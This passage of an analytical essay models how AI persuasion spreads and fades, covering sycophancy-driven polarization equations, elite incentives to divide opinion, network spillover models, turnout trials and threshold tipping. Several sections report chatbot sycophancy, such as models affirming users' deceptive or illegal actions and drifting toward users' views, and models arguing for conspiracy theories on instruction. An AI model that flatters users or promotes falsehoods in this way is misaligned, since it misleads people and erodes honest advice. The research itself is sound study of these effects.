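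The weakest assumption is that people keep every gain. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their 2026 experiments that September, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. (The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.) In the earlier formula for repeated conversations, with a retention of 0.76 a week, weekly steps of 0.075 add up to no more than about 0.31, so the person never gets past 0.61 and the broadcast at 0.9 stays out of range. With daily conversations and the same rate of fading, the person reaches 0.71 in six days, which is just within range. An analyst who models a stepwise campaign therefore has to specify how often the conversations happen. If the campaign stops at 0.75 and 14% of the shift survives, the person ends up at about 0.36.

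Friends can stop the process too. Closing half the gap means giving the message and one's own opinion equal weight. If a friend with the same weight stays at 0.3 whatever happens, the person gets stuck at 0.45, where the friend's pull cancels the AI's. If the friend also listens to the person, both eventually rise by about 0.03 a round, and the person passes 0.7 after 13 rounds instead of six. If the AI system has twice the friend's weight, four messages move the person more than 0.2 from the friend, who then no longer has any influence.

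Talking to an AI might also weaken the friend's influence directly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in which AI that readily affirmed people's views changed how they approached their closest relationships. Someone can find a friend more tiring without ignoring the friend's politics, so this is only a reason to vary the friend's weight in the model.

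### A message that leans towards the receiver

Tailoring to the position can matter even when the AI has no aim of its own. In their September 2026 model, Michaud and Jansson examine whether this tailoring can drive two groups apart. Opinions run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. As before, $x_+$ and $x_-$ are the groups' average opinions, $m$ is their midpoint and $p$ is half the distance between them.

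| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | Sender reformulation | How an AI rewrites a message before anyone receives it |
| η | Assortativity | How much each group hears its own side: 0 if both hear the same mix, 1 if each hears only itself |
| τ | Tailoring | How far the delivered message moves towards the receiver's opinion, from 0 to 1 |
| β | Gain | How strongly people respond to the message they receive |

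A message goes through these in order. The AI rewrites what people express, the two groups' messages mix, a second AI step adapts the mixture to the receiver, and the receiver responds. For the first group,

$$z_+ = \frac{1+\eta}{2}\,\Phi(x_+) + \frac{1-\eta}{2}\,\Phi(x_-)$$

$$h_+ = (1-\tau)\,z_+ + \tau x_+$$

$$\frac{dx_+}{dt} = \tanh(\beta h_+) - x_+$$

and the other group follows the same equations with the signs swapped. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With β = 2, a message at 0.1 pulls people towards about 0.2, so they respond as if it were twice as strong. A message at 0.8 pulls them towards 0.92, a much smaller exaggeration.

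To find out when a small difference between the groups grows, put them just either side of neutral, at $p$ and $-p$. Near zero, reformulation multiplies an opinion by its slope there, Φ′(0), so the groups express $\Phi'(0)p$ and $-\Phi'(0)p$. Mixing leaves a fraction η of this difference:

$$z_+ \approx \eta\,\Phi'(0)\,p$$

Tailoring then adds part of the receiver's own opinion:

$$h_+ \approx \left[\tau + (1-\tau)\,\eta\,\Phi'(0)\right] p$$

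Since tanh(β*h*) is close to β*h* when *h* is small, the separation changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \left\{\beta\left[\tau + (1-\tau)\,\eta\,\Phi'(0)\right] - 1\right\} p$$

The separation grows if the expression in curly brackets is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The boundary is

$$\beta\left[\tau + (1-\tau)\,\eta\,\Phi'(0)\right] = 1$$

### When a split appears and when it lasts

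When η = 0, both groups hear exactly the same mix. If β = 2 as well, the boundary becomes 2τ = 1, so a polarized state first appears at τ = 0.5. That state lasts only if τ is at least about 0.623.

The delay occurs because a slight drift by both groups in the same direction can grow. The shared sources and the tailoring both move with the groups, so each group's message moves by the full amount of the drift. People's response then multiplies the drift by $2(1-p^2)$. If this multiplier is more than 1, the drift grows until both groups end up on the same side. The multiplier falls below 1 once $p$ exceeds 0.707, because tanh flattens as the groups become more extreme. In the polarized state $p = \tanh(2\tau p)$, so $p$ reaches 0.707 when τ ≈ 0.623.

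| τ | Positions in the polarized state | Small shared drift multiplied by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | – | Any small separation shrinks |
| 0.6 | −0.66 and 0.66 | 1.13 | The groups slide to the same side |
| 0.7 | −0.81 and 0.81 | 0.67 | The split lasts |

Even at τ = 0.7, the two groups can agree, at about 0.96 or −0.96, instead of polarizing. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the groups reach depends on where they start. Near neutral, a shared lean grows at a rate of β − 1 = 1 and the separation at only 2τ − 1 = 0.4, so agreement is favored unless the groups begin almost evenly balanced or already far apart.

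The choice of β matters at least as much as the tailoring. With β = 2 and no tailoring, a population that starts near neutral ends up agreeing at one extreme, because people overreact to everything they hear. With β = 1 and η = 0, reaching the boundary would require τ = 1, and even then the groups would only stay where they were. Strong tailoring therefore polarizes a population only if people also adopt views more extreme than those in the messages they receive.

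Personalized AI persuasion polarizes people more easily when they already favour information that suits their views. Michaud and Jansson represent this habit with a parameter $k_A$ in a different update rule. With η = 0, the boundary becomes $k_A/2 + \beta\tau = 1$. At $k_A = 1$ and β = 2, a polarized state appears at τ = 0.25, compared with 0.5 without the habit. An analyst who saw only the two camps could not tell how much of the split came from the habit and how much from the AI.

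### Rewriting for the sender and rewriting for the receiver

Suppose the two groups are at 0.6 and −0.2, and each hears an equal mix of both groups' posts. Without any AI, both receive the average, 0.2. An AI that makes every post one and a half times as strong changes the sources to 0.9 and −0.3, so both groups now receive 0.3. The AI has changed what everyone hears, but both groups still hear the same thing.

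An AI that adapts the mixture to each receiver with τ = 0.5 sends 0.4 to the first group and 0 to the second. The sources are identical, but each group's message includes some of its own opinion. Each group responds to its message, which makes the next messages differ even more. This feedback occurs even without an echo chamber, when everybody reads the same newspapers but asks a chatbot to interpret them.

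Reformulation can contribute to polarization only once the groups hear their own side more than the other, because Φ′(0) appears in the formula only multiplied by η. With β = 2 and no tailoring, a polarized state appears at η = 0.5 if the AI leaves posts alone. If the AI makes mild opinions 1.67 times as strong, η = 0.3 is enough, and if it halves them, the groups have to be completely separate. The editing tool in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model works on the sender's side, so an analyst studying such a tool needs good data on who hears whom. For a private chatbot, measuring τ is more urgent.

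Michaud and Jansson use no data and don't conclude that personalization is polarizing in general. Their model tracks only each group's average, so it can't represent a group splitting or a third one forming. The two groups are also mirror images of each other, which is rare in real populations.

### Do chatbots lean towards their users?

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests testing a chatbot by asking whether films are getting longer or it's just you, then asking the same about films getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone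 or breaking the law.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to measuring τ. They had 266 people consider one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement against their own view, and the others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue the opposite side. In some of the debates the chatbot also had the person's demographic details, self-description and opinions.

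Participants' opinions hardly changed. On a 5-point scale, their answers changed by 0.12 more after a standard debate than after the fixed statement, and by 0.18 more after a personalized one, and either difference could be due to chance. The chatbot's position shifted by about 1.2 points in the standard debates and 1.46 in the personalized ones. The gap between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's position moved towards neutral, usually without changing sides.

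A chatbot that moves 1.2 points across a gap of 3.5 has a τ of about 0.35, and the personalized version has a τ of about 0.41. If both groups heard the same sources, separation would grow only if β were above 2.9 at the first value of τ, or above 2.4 at the second. These estimates are rough because Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction, which overstates the drift towards the user, and because the difference between the two chatbots may be chance. A company could presumably also train a chatbot to hold its position more firmly. But the result is a problem for any model in which a chatbot holds a fixed position, since this one was instructed to hold its position and still shifted within ten minutes.

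### Whether agreement makes people more extreme

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the broadest test so far, found that talking to a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The study covered 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, but the conversation still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

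A second chatbot, instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning, supported the user with 77% of the considerations it raised, compared with 62% for the ordinary one. It left people about as far apart as they would have been without a conversation. So sycophancy pushed towards polarization, but only enough to cancel the effect of everything else the chatbot told them.

Michaud and Jansson's equations give this pattern when β = 1 and both groups hear the same sources. The separation then changes at a rate of $(\tau - 1)p$. It shrinks when tailoring is moderate, shrinks more slowly when tailoring is strong, and does not change when people hear their own opinion back. The experiment probably showed this pattern because even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hadn't thought of. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate.

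The effects of three minutes of investment advice may be weak evidence about politics, where people have already heard most of the arguments. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation.

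The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and chatbots shifted them only sometimes, when instructed to agree or disagree. The role of facts also suggests how a gain above 1 could arise. A chatbot that supplies five new facts in favour of the user's opinion gives them a reason to go further, while one that only repeats the opinion does not.

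Agreement alone could have the same effect if people mistake it for evidence. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a hunch and treats each "yes" from a chatbot as independent evidence that favours the hunch by three to two. Three yeses take them to 84%. If the chatbot would have said yes to anything, they should still be at 60%. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational reasoner can spiral into false confidence this way, though the model doesn't show that this is common.

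*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is evidence against it. The researchers told an AI to strengthen some participants' political views and weaken others'. Across housing, immigration and economic policy, the conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that any of them increased it. This is hard to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' finding on certainty. An analyst should treat neither result as settled and run the model with β both above and below 1.

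Users' preferences will influence how much future systems tailor their messages. Eder and colleagues found that people had more trust in chatbots that shared their opinion, and in Rathje and colleagues' experiments people chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Yet participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to like agreement up to a point, and current products may already be near that point. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, whose sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

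### An actor who prefers a divided public

Some persuaders might want a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policy, can pay to change public opinion, and doesn't know which policy it will want next. An even split is useful to this elite because a small shift in opinion can then give either side a majority.

Let $q$ be the share of the public that supports policy A. Moving it to $q'$ costs the elite $k(q'-q)^2$, so large shifts cost disproportionately more, and the elite gains 1 in each period in which it gets the policy it wants. Suppose $k = 10$, 70% of the public supports A, and the elite wants A now but is equally likely to want A or B in the next period. If the elite does nothing now, there is a 50% chance that it will have to lower support to 50% later, the level at which Kunievsky lets the elite decide.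 That would cost 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.20. The elite does best by lowering support to 63.3% now, even though it currently wants A, because this costs 0.04 today and an expected 0.09 later, or 0.13 in total.

When persuasion is cheaper, an elite can also gain by dividing a public that mostly agrees. With 90% support and a persuasion cost of $k = 10$, the elite leaves opinion alone, because preparing for a change of course would cost more than it is worth. If $k$ falls to 5, the elite does best by lowering support to about 77%. Kunievsky proves that in the long run a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion never slows movement towards one.

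In Kunievsky's other version, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. A public split 63 to 37 is now risky for the elite in power, since the rival can flip the majority at a cost of 0.18 and gain 1. With $k = 10$, the elite in power does better to raise support from 70% to 82%, where overturning the majority would cost the rival as much as it would gain. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. With $k = 5$, support is not safe until it reaches 95%, so cheaper persuasion makes the elite push for more agreement. Below $k = 4$, no level of support is safe, because the rival would gain more than it spent even if it had to overturn a unanimous public. In Kunievsky's simulations over 600 periods, opinion then converges on an even split again.

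The result depends heavily on the elite not knowing which policy it will want later. A campaign that will always want policy A has no reason to reduce support for it, so the result does not apply to most persuaders in this field's models, whose aims never change. The result also depends on opinion staying where the elite moves it. If most of a shift fades within months, as in the 2026 experiments, an elite that prepares the public today has to persuade people again before it can use the preparation.

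Kunievsky also measures polarization only by how close the public is to a 50–50 split. On that measure, a country where everyone is nearly indifferent and half lean each way is as polarized as one split evenly between fiercely opposed camps. An elite that wants to win majorities easily would prefer the indifferent country, because people with weak opinions are easier to move. In this model, the elite therefore has a reason to keep votes close, but no reason to create the distant camps that appear in Michaud and Jansson's model.

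The shifts in these examples, 7 to 25 percentage points of the whole public, are also far larger than any a campaign can now buy. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of advertising to American adults, with or without a chatbot, would persuade well under 1% of them.

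## Adding the network: how much of a changed belief reaches other people

Someone persuaded by an AI system may go on to persuade friends. In the standard averaging models, this often doesn't increase a campaign's total effect, because the friends also pull the persuaded person back. Suppose two friends both start at 0.4, and each gives equal weight to their own opinion and the other's. If a conversation with an AI moves one of them to 0.6, both are at 0.5 a round later. The friend has gained 0.1 and the persuaded person has lost 0.1, so their average is the same as it was straight after the conversation.

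### When averaging adds nothing

Adding up everyone's next opinion under DeGroot averaging shows when this happens in a larger network:

$$\sum_i x_i(t+1) = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\Big)\, x_j(t)$$

The bracket is the total weight that people, including person $j$, place on $j$'s opinion. If it equals 1 for everybody, the weights are balanced and the sum of opinions never changes. This happens, for example, when any two friends give each other the same weight. With balanced weights, the multiplier after a one-off push is exactly 1, whoever the persuader reached.

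In the running example, 5% of the electorate are still about 3.3 points higher a month after their conversations, so the direct effect averages 0.17 points across the electorate. With balanced weights, discussion among friends spreads this change until everyone is 0.17 points higher, without changing the average.

If the weights are unbalanced, the multiplier is the average influence of the people reached divided by the average influence in the population. A campaign whose respondents have twice the average influence ends up with 0.33 points, and one whose respondents have half the average ends up with 0.08.

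Suppose one person has four friends who don't know each other, and everyone gives half the weight to their own opinion and splits the rest equally among their friends. Influence is then proportional to the number of friends, so the middle person has an influence of 1/2 and each of the others 1/8. Raising the middle person's belief by 0.1 eventually raises all five beliefs by 0.05, a multiplier of 2.5. Raising one of the others' beliefs by 0.1 eventually raises all five by 0.0125, a multiplier of about 0.6. A persuader that picks people at random gets a multiplier of 1 on average, so amplification in this model requires respondents with more friends than average, and the people who answer a campaign's texts could just as easily have fewer.

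The 0.17 also depends on how second-hand changes fade. If they fade at the same rate as changes in the people who had the conversations, applying the decay before or after the discussion gives the same total. If friends hear the argument in the first few days and then keep their new opinions, the total could stay closer to the initial 0.5 points.

### People who keep part of their starting view

DeGroot averaging assumes that people will eventually give up their original opinions completely. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 model lets them stay partly attached to those opinions:

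$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s starting view, which stays fixed, and $\lambda$ is the weight people give to what they hear. The survey *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview* (2025) defines $\lambda$ as a person's susceptibility to other people's opinions. At $\lambda = 1$ the rule is DeGroot averaging, and at $\lambda = 0$ nobody's view changes. Between those values, disagreement can last. For example, if two friends start at 0.2 and 0.8 and listen only to each other, with $\lambda = 0.5$, they settle at 0.4 and 0.6.

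Balanced weights conserve the average here too. Once opinions stop moving, the population's average $\bar{x}$ must satisfy

$$\bar{x} = \lambda \bar{x} + (1-\lambda)\bar{u}$$

so $\bar{x} = \bar{u}$. People's opinions differ from their starting views, but the average does not.

A common variant keeps the average constant even when some people have many more friends than others. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) gives everyone's starting view a weight of 1 and each mutual friendship its own weight. In the five-person example, with a weight of 1 per friendship, the person in the middle gives a fifth of the total weight to their own starting view, while each of the others gives half. If an AI system raises the middle person's starting view by 0.1, that person settles 0.033 higher and each friend 0.017 higher. These rises add up to 0.1,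 so the multiplier is 1, compared with 2.5 before. It is lower because the middle person, who still has the most listeners, now holds least firmly to what the AI said. An analyst who expects a campaign to gain from reaching well-connected people is therefore also assuming that they hold their views about as firmly as everyone else.

### One measured effect, two readings

An experiment might show that an AI system's conversations raise the average by an amount $a$. An analyst can put that number into the Friedkin-Johnsen model as a change in people's starting views, which gives

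$$\bar{x} = \lambda\bar{x} + (1-\lambda)(\bar{u} + a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{x} = \bar{u} + a$$

or as a push that the persuader repeats in every round:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda\bar{x} + (1-\lambda)\bar{u} + a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{x} = \bar{u} + \frac{a}{1-\lambda}$$

Under the starting-view reading, the final change is $a$ and the multiplier is 1. Under the repeated push, the final change is $1/(1-\lambda)$ times the measured effect, or twice the measured effect at $\lambda = 0.5$. The table shows both cases for the 0.17 points in the running example, along with a push that changes people's current opinions once but not their starting views.

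| Round | Changed starting view | Push in every round | Single push to current opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Long run | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |

So the same experiment can give forecasts of no effect, 0.17 points or 0.33 points. The last figure is very sensitive to $\lambda$, because the ratio rises to 5 at $\lambda = 0.8$ and to 10 at $\lambda = 0.9$.

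The doubling comes from repetition, not from spillover between people. If we remove every friendship and let each person give the weight $\lambda$ to their own previous opinion, the repeated push still moves the average to 0.33. The ratio is between the accumulated result of many pushes and the result of one. Running a model with and without its links separates the network's effect from the effect of repetition.

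The starting-view reading fits a campaign that has one conversation with each voter, provided the analyst enters only the part of the effect that lasts. The repeated-push reading fits an assistant that people consult all the time, but the analyst has to enter the effect of one round. The result of the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues already includes the effect of repetition, as does the 2.1 points calculated earlier for weekly conversations, so multiplying either by $1/(1-\lambda)$ would count the repetition twice.

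### Checking a published model

The update formula usually shows whether a paper models persuasion as a one-time effect or a repeated push. The effect is one-time if the persuader appears only in the starting views, and repeated if the formula has a separate term for the persuader that acts at every step.

Tsirtsis and colleagues had language models rewrite human posts on contested topics, measured how far the rewriting moved each post for or against, and applied that bias as a push in each of 100 rounds. Their $\lambda$ is stubbornness, the reverse of the $\lambda$ in this section. In this section's notation, their ratio for balanced networks approaches $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ as the edits become lighter. This is smaller than $1/(1-\lambda)$ because the AI alters only what people hear from others, which has a weight of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the ratio is 1, so the AI's repeated editing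 shifts the average by no more than the bias of a single round.

That formula doesn't depend on who is connected to whom, so any balanced network gives the same answer, including one in which people read only their own edited posts. The ratio of 8.9 from the Twitter simulations is harder to interpret, because follower networks are rarely balanced and the AI's bias there varied with the opinion in the post. For the balanced formula to give 8.9, people would have to place at least 90% of the weight on what others appear to think.

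Out and colleagues model a media source that never changes its opinion. Suppose everyone has nine friends and gives the source just under 5% of the total weight. In the first round, the source moves the average about 5% of the way to its own position. In the long run, it moves the average a third of the way, seven times as far. If the source updated its opinion like everyone else, the conservation rule would apply to it too. It would add only one starting view to the total, so in a population of 1,000 it could shift the average by at most 0.001. A chatbot that moves toward one user's view but starts the next conversation from its original position is much closer to the unchanging source.

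The symbol $\lambda$ can also be ambiguous. A value of 0.9 implies a ratio of 10 if $\lambda$ means susceptibility and about 1.1 if it means stubbornness. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) instead uses α for resistance.

A simulation can also include a repeated push by accident. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted several update rules to discussions among language models. Adding a constant pull towards an opinion specific to the model and topic reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. When language models stand in for people, the simulated population may therefore drift towards the model's own opinion, even without an outside persuader.

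### Trials that counted friends' votes

The best evidence that one person's reaction to a message changes other people comes from campaigns to get people to vote. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned American Facebook users to three groups on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 98% saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. One small group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder.

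The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. The reminder with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the version without them had no detectable effect. A user's chance of voting rose by 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who received the reminder with faces. Close friends were the people a user interacted with most on Facebook, about 10 per user. Reminders sent to other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on the user's turnout. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message added about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, so the total effect was about 5.7 times the direct effect.

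That multiplier is very uncertain. The direct effect has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.72. The effect per close friend was just outside the range expected by chance (−0.18 to 0.17). The researchers also multiplied the effect per friend by the number of close friends, which assumes that the tenth friend's reminder adds as much as the first's.

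Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 points and a further effect of 0.10 points for each close friend. They used a stricter definition of a close friend, which left about five per person. They estimated that the experiment produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends, a multiplier of 3.

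Studies of households have found less spillover. In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters. The person who answered the door heard an appeal either to vote or to recycle, and Nickerson compared turnout among the other voters in those homes. About 60% of the voting appeal's effect passed to them. In *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017) texted young Danes and found that about 30% of the effect spilled over to others in the household, even parents. The others were unlikely to see the texts, so this study is the closest of the four to a private conversation with an AI.

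| Study | Effect on others, relative to direct effect | Implied multiplier | 0.17 points would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and colleagues | 4.7 times | 5.7 | 0.94 |
| Jones and colleagues | 2 times | 3 | 0.50 |
| Nickerson | 0.6 times | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 0.3 times | 1.3 | 0.22 |

The last column shows how much the choice of study would matter if opinions spread the way turnout does, but they probably don't. Few people will argue against voting, whereas someone who has just changed their mind about immigration may well have friends who disagree. Voting is also easy to copy. Reminding a friend to vote doesn't make a person less likely to vote, so turnout has no equivalent of the pull that cancels the gain under balanced averaging.

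Some opinion change may spread like a reminder. The large policy experiments suggest that AI persuades mostly by supplying facts, and people can repeat a fact to a friend without becoming less convinced of it themselves. If people pass on what an AI told them in this way, averaging models underestimate the spillover. The turnout trials show only that multipliers above 1 are possible for some behaviour, so an analyst modeling opinion should start from 1 and give a specific reason for anything higher.

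### What people believe and what they post

A person has to express a belief before it can spread to others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a large gap between what people came to believe and what they were willing to post.

In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two effects could easily be due to chance.

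In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. Costello and colleagues counted someone as willing to post if that rating was above 50 out of 100. After conversations that argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

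Promoting the theory had much less effect on posts. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for the theory, more than the 17.1 points it lowered belief when it argued against. Yet the share of people willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points, which might be due to chance. Grok 4 had similar results, and Gemini 3 Pro had no clear effect on posts supporting the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them, so people assigned to it became less likely to post in favour.

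Suppose 100 people talk to an AI that argues against a theory and another 100 talk to Claude, which argues for it. The changes in belief roughly cancel. But about 15 fewer people would post in favour and 17 more would post against, so friends who saw only the posts would think opinion had moved against the theory. A model in which people pass on their beliefs unchanged would not capture this. The analyst can fix it by using separate rules for who changes their mind and who speaks up.

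That rule cannot depend on belief alone. When the AI argued against a theory, what people were willing to post improved even if their belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they share when it might be false, partly to protect their reputation. If so, the asymmetry may be much weaker for ordinary policy opinions, which people can hold without embarrassment. The study also measured only what people said they would share, and their friends never saw the posts, because the researchers did not want to encourage people to publish conspiracy theories.

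### A bot that changes whom people follow

The models so far keep the links between people fixed, but a persuader may also change those links. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement, saw three responses and could revise their answer. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, one came from a bot that knew whether the statement was true and tailored its argument to the person's likely news sources and style of reasoning. Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow, and repeated the process with two more statements.

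People who saw the bot moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. (A table in the preprint reverses the two groups' labels, but the text and figures agree on these values.) About 70% of people who could follow the bot did so at least once, and about 38% followed it in all three rounds. These follow rates may matter more to a modeler than the change in belief, because following exposes people to the bot's influence repeatedly instead of once.

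Proma and colleagues also report that people with the bot chose to follow more accurate humans. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. These averages exclude the most accurate account each person followed, which is the bot for anyone who followed it. This exclusion may create part of the difference. If all five scores were equally common and people chose without regard to accuracy, someone who followed the bot and two humans would have both humans counted, and they would average 2.0. Someone who followed three humans would have only the two less accurate ones counted, and they would average 2.6. The evidence that people followed the bot is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed which humans they followed.

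The study had no bot that gave the same facts without tailoring them, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of personalization. They also don't measure spillover. Everyone in the treatment group had their own bot, so nobody in those networks could have changed their beliefs only because of other people.

### The missing measurement

No study has yet measured how far an opinion changed by an AI conversation spreads through a real network of friends. Researchers could adapt Nickerson's design to measure this. An AI would talk with one member of each couple, discussing a neutral subject in a randomly chosen half of the couples and a policy in the rest. The researchers would later survey both partners.

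Suppose partners listen only to each other and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the conversation raises one partner's starting view by 10 points, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts that this partner's view will settle 6.7 points higher and the other's 3.3 points higher. If people pass on arguments the way they pass on reminders to vote, the other partner could still gain 3.3 points while the first keeps all 10. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 900 couples in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point gain.

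Telling the two explanations apart would take more couples, because opinions also fade without any pull from a partner. The researchers could ask a random half of the couples to discuss the policy and the rest to avoid discussing it. If the persuaded partner's opinion fades more in the couples who discuss it, the other partner is pulling it back, as the averaging models predict.

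## Checking whether a small push can tip a population

Under the averaging rules in the previous section, doubling a campaign's direct effect doubles its final effect. In a population that can tip, a push may have almost no effect until it passes a critical size, and then change nearly everyone's beliefs. Several mechanisms can cause tipping, each under its own condition.

### When each convert wins over more than one other

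In a simple contagion, as *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines it, every contact with a convert has the same independent chance of converting someone, as in standard models of disease. If each convert wins over $R$ others on average, and $R$ is below 1, one initial convert leads to a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

If each convert persuades an average of $R$ others, one initial convert leads to a total of 2 converts at $R = 0.5$ and 10 at $R = 0.9$, counting the first. Above 1, the spread continues until too few unconverted people remain to sustain it. Unless it dies out early by chance, about 31% of a population where everyone mixes end up converted at $R = 1.2$, even if very few people started it.

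$R$ is roughly the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of converting each one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) therefore puts the critical chance at one divided by the average number of contacts. If people average ten contacts, the chance of converting each one must be above 10% for a belief to keep spreading.

People persuaded by an AI would probably each convert fewer than one other person on average. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation changed yes-or-no answers by 21 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary online workers moved opinion about a third as far as the AI did. If that ratio carries over, an ordinary person converts about 7% of the people they argue with, so they need about 14 full conversations with people who don't yet agree to produce one convert. This estimate combines two studies, and friends may persuade better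 than paid strangers. But few people are likely to have 14 political arguments before their own change of mind fades.

In the Facebook turnout trials, the effect on friends was 2 to 4.7 times the direct effect. These ratios don't show that $R$ is well above 1, because people who would have voted anyway could also pass on the reminder. An AI's arguments could likewise spread through people who already agreed with them.

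### A crowd with thresholds

Some decisions depend on how many others have already made them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person riots, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

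In a large population, let $F(r)$ be the share of people whose threshold is at or below $r$. If a share $r(t)$ has joined by round $t$, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

Participation stops growing at the first level where $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six in 100 as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2 points, then jumped to nearly 100.

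Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points, a little below that critical value, and a campaign persuades some randomly chosen people to act regardless of what others do.

| Persuaded to act regardless | Acting in the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 3% | 5.5% |
| 4% | nearly everyone |

In the running example, 5% of the electorate have a conversation. If 21% of them change their answer, the campaign has persuaded about 1% of the electorate, and the population doesn't tip.

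Reaching 4% would not be enough if the effect faded quickly. Participation climbs slowly at first, taking about 19 rounds to pass 14%, the level above which it sustains itself. If the persuaded people lose their commitment before then, participation falls back to 0.8%. An opposing campaign can also stall participation at about 8% by persuading 6% of people never to join.

The outcome is so sensitive to one person partly because the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people occasionally act too early or fail to act. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical value, strict thresholds produced a full cascade about a quarter of the time. With an average error rate of 3%, all of these groups reached full participation, usually within 25 rounds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable.

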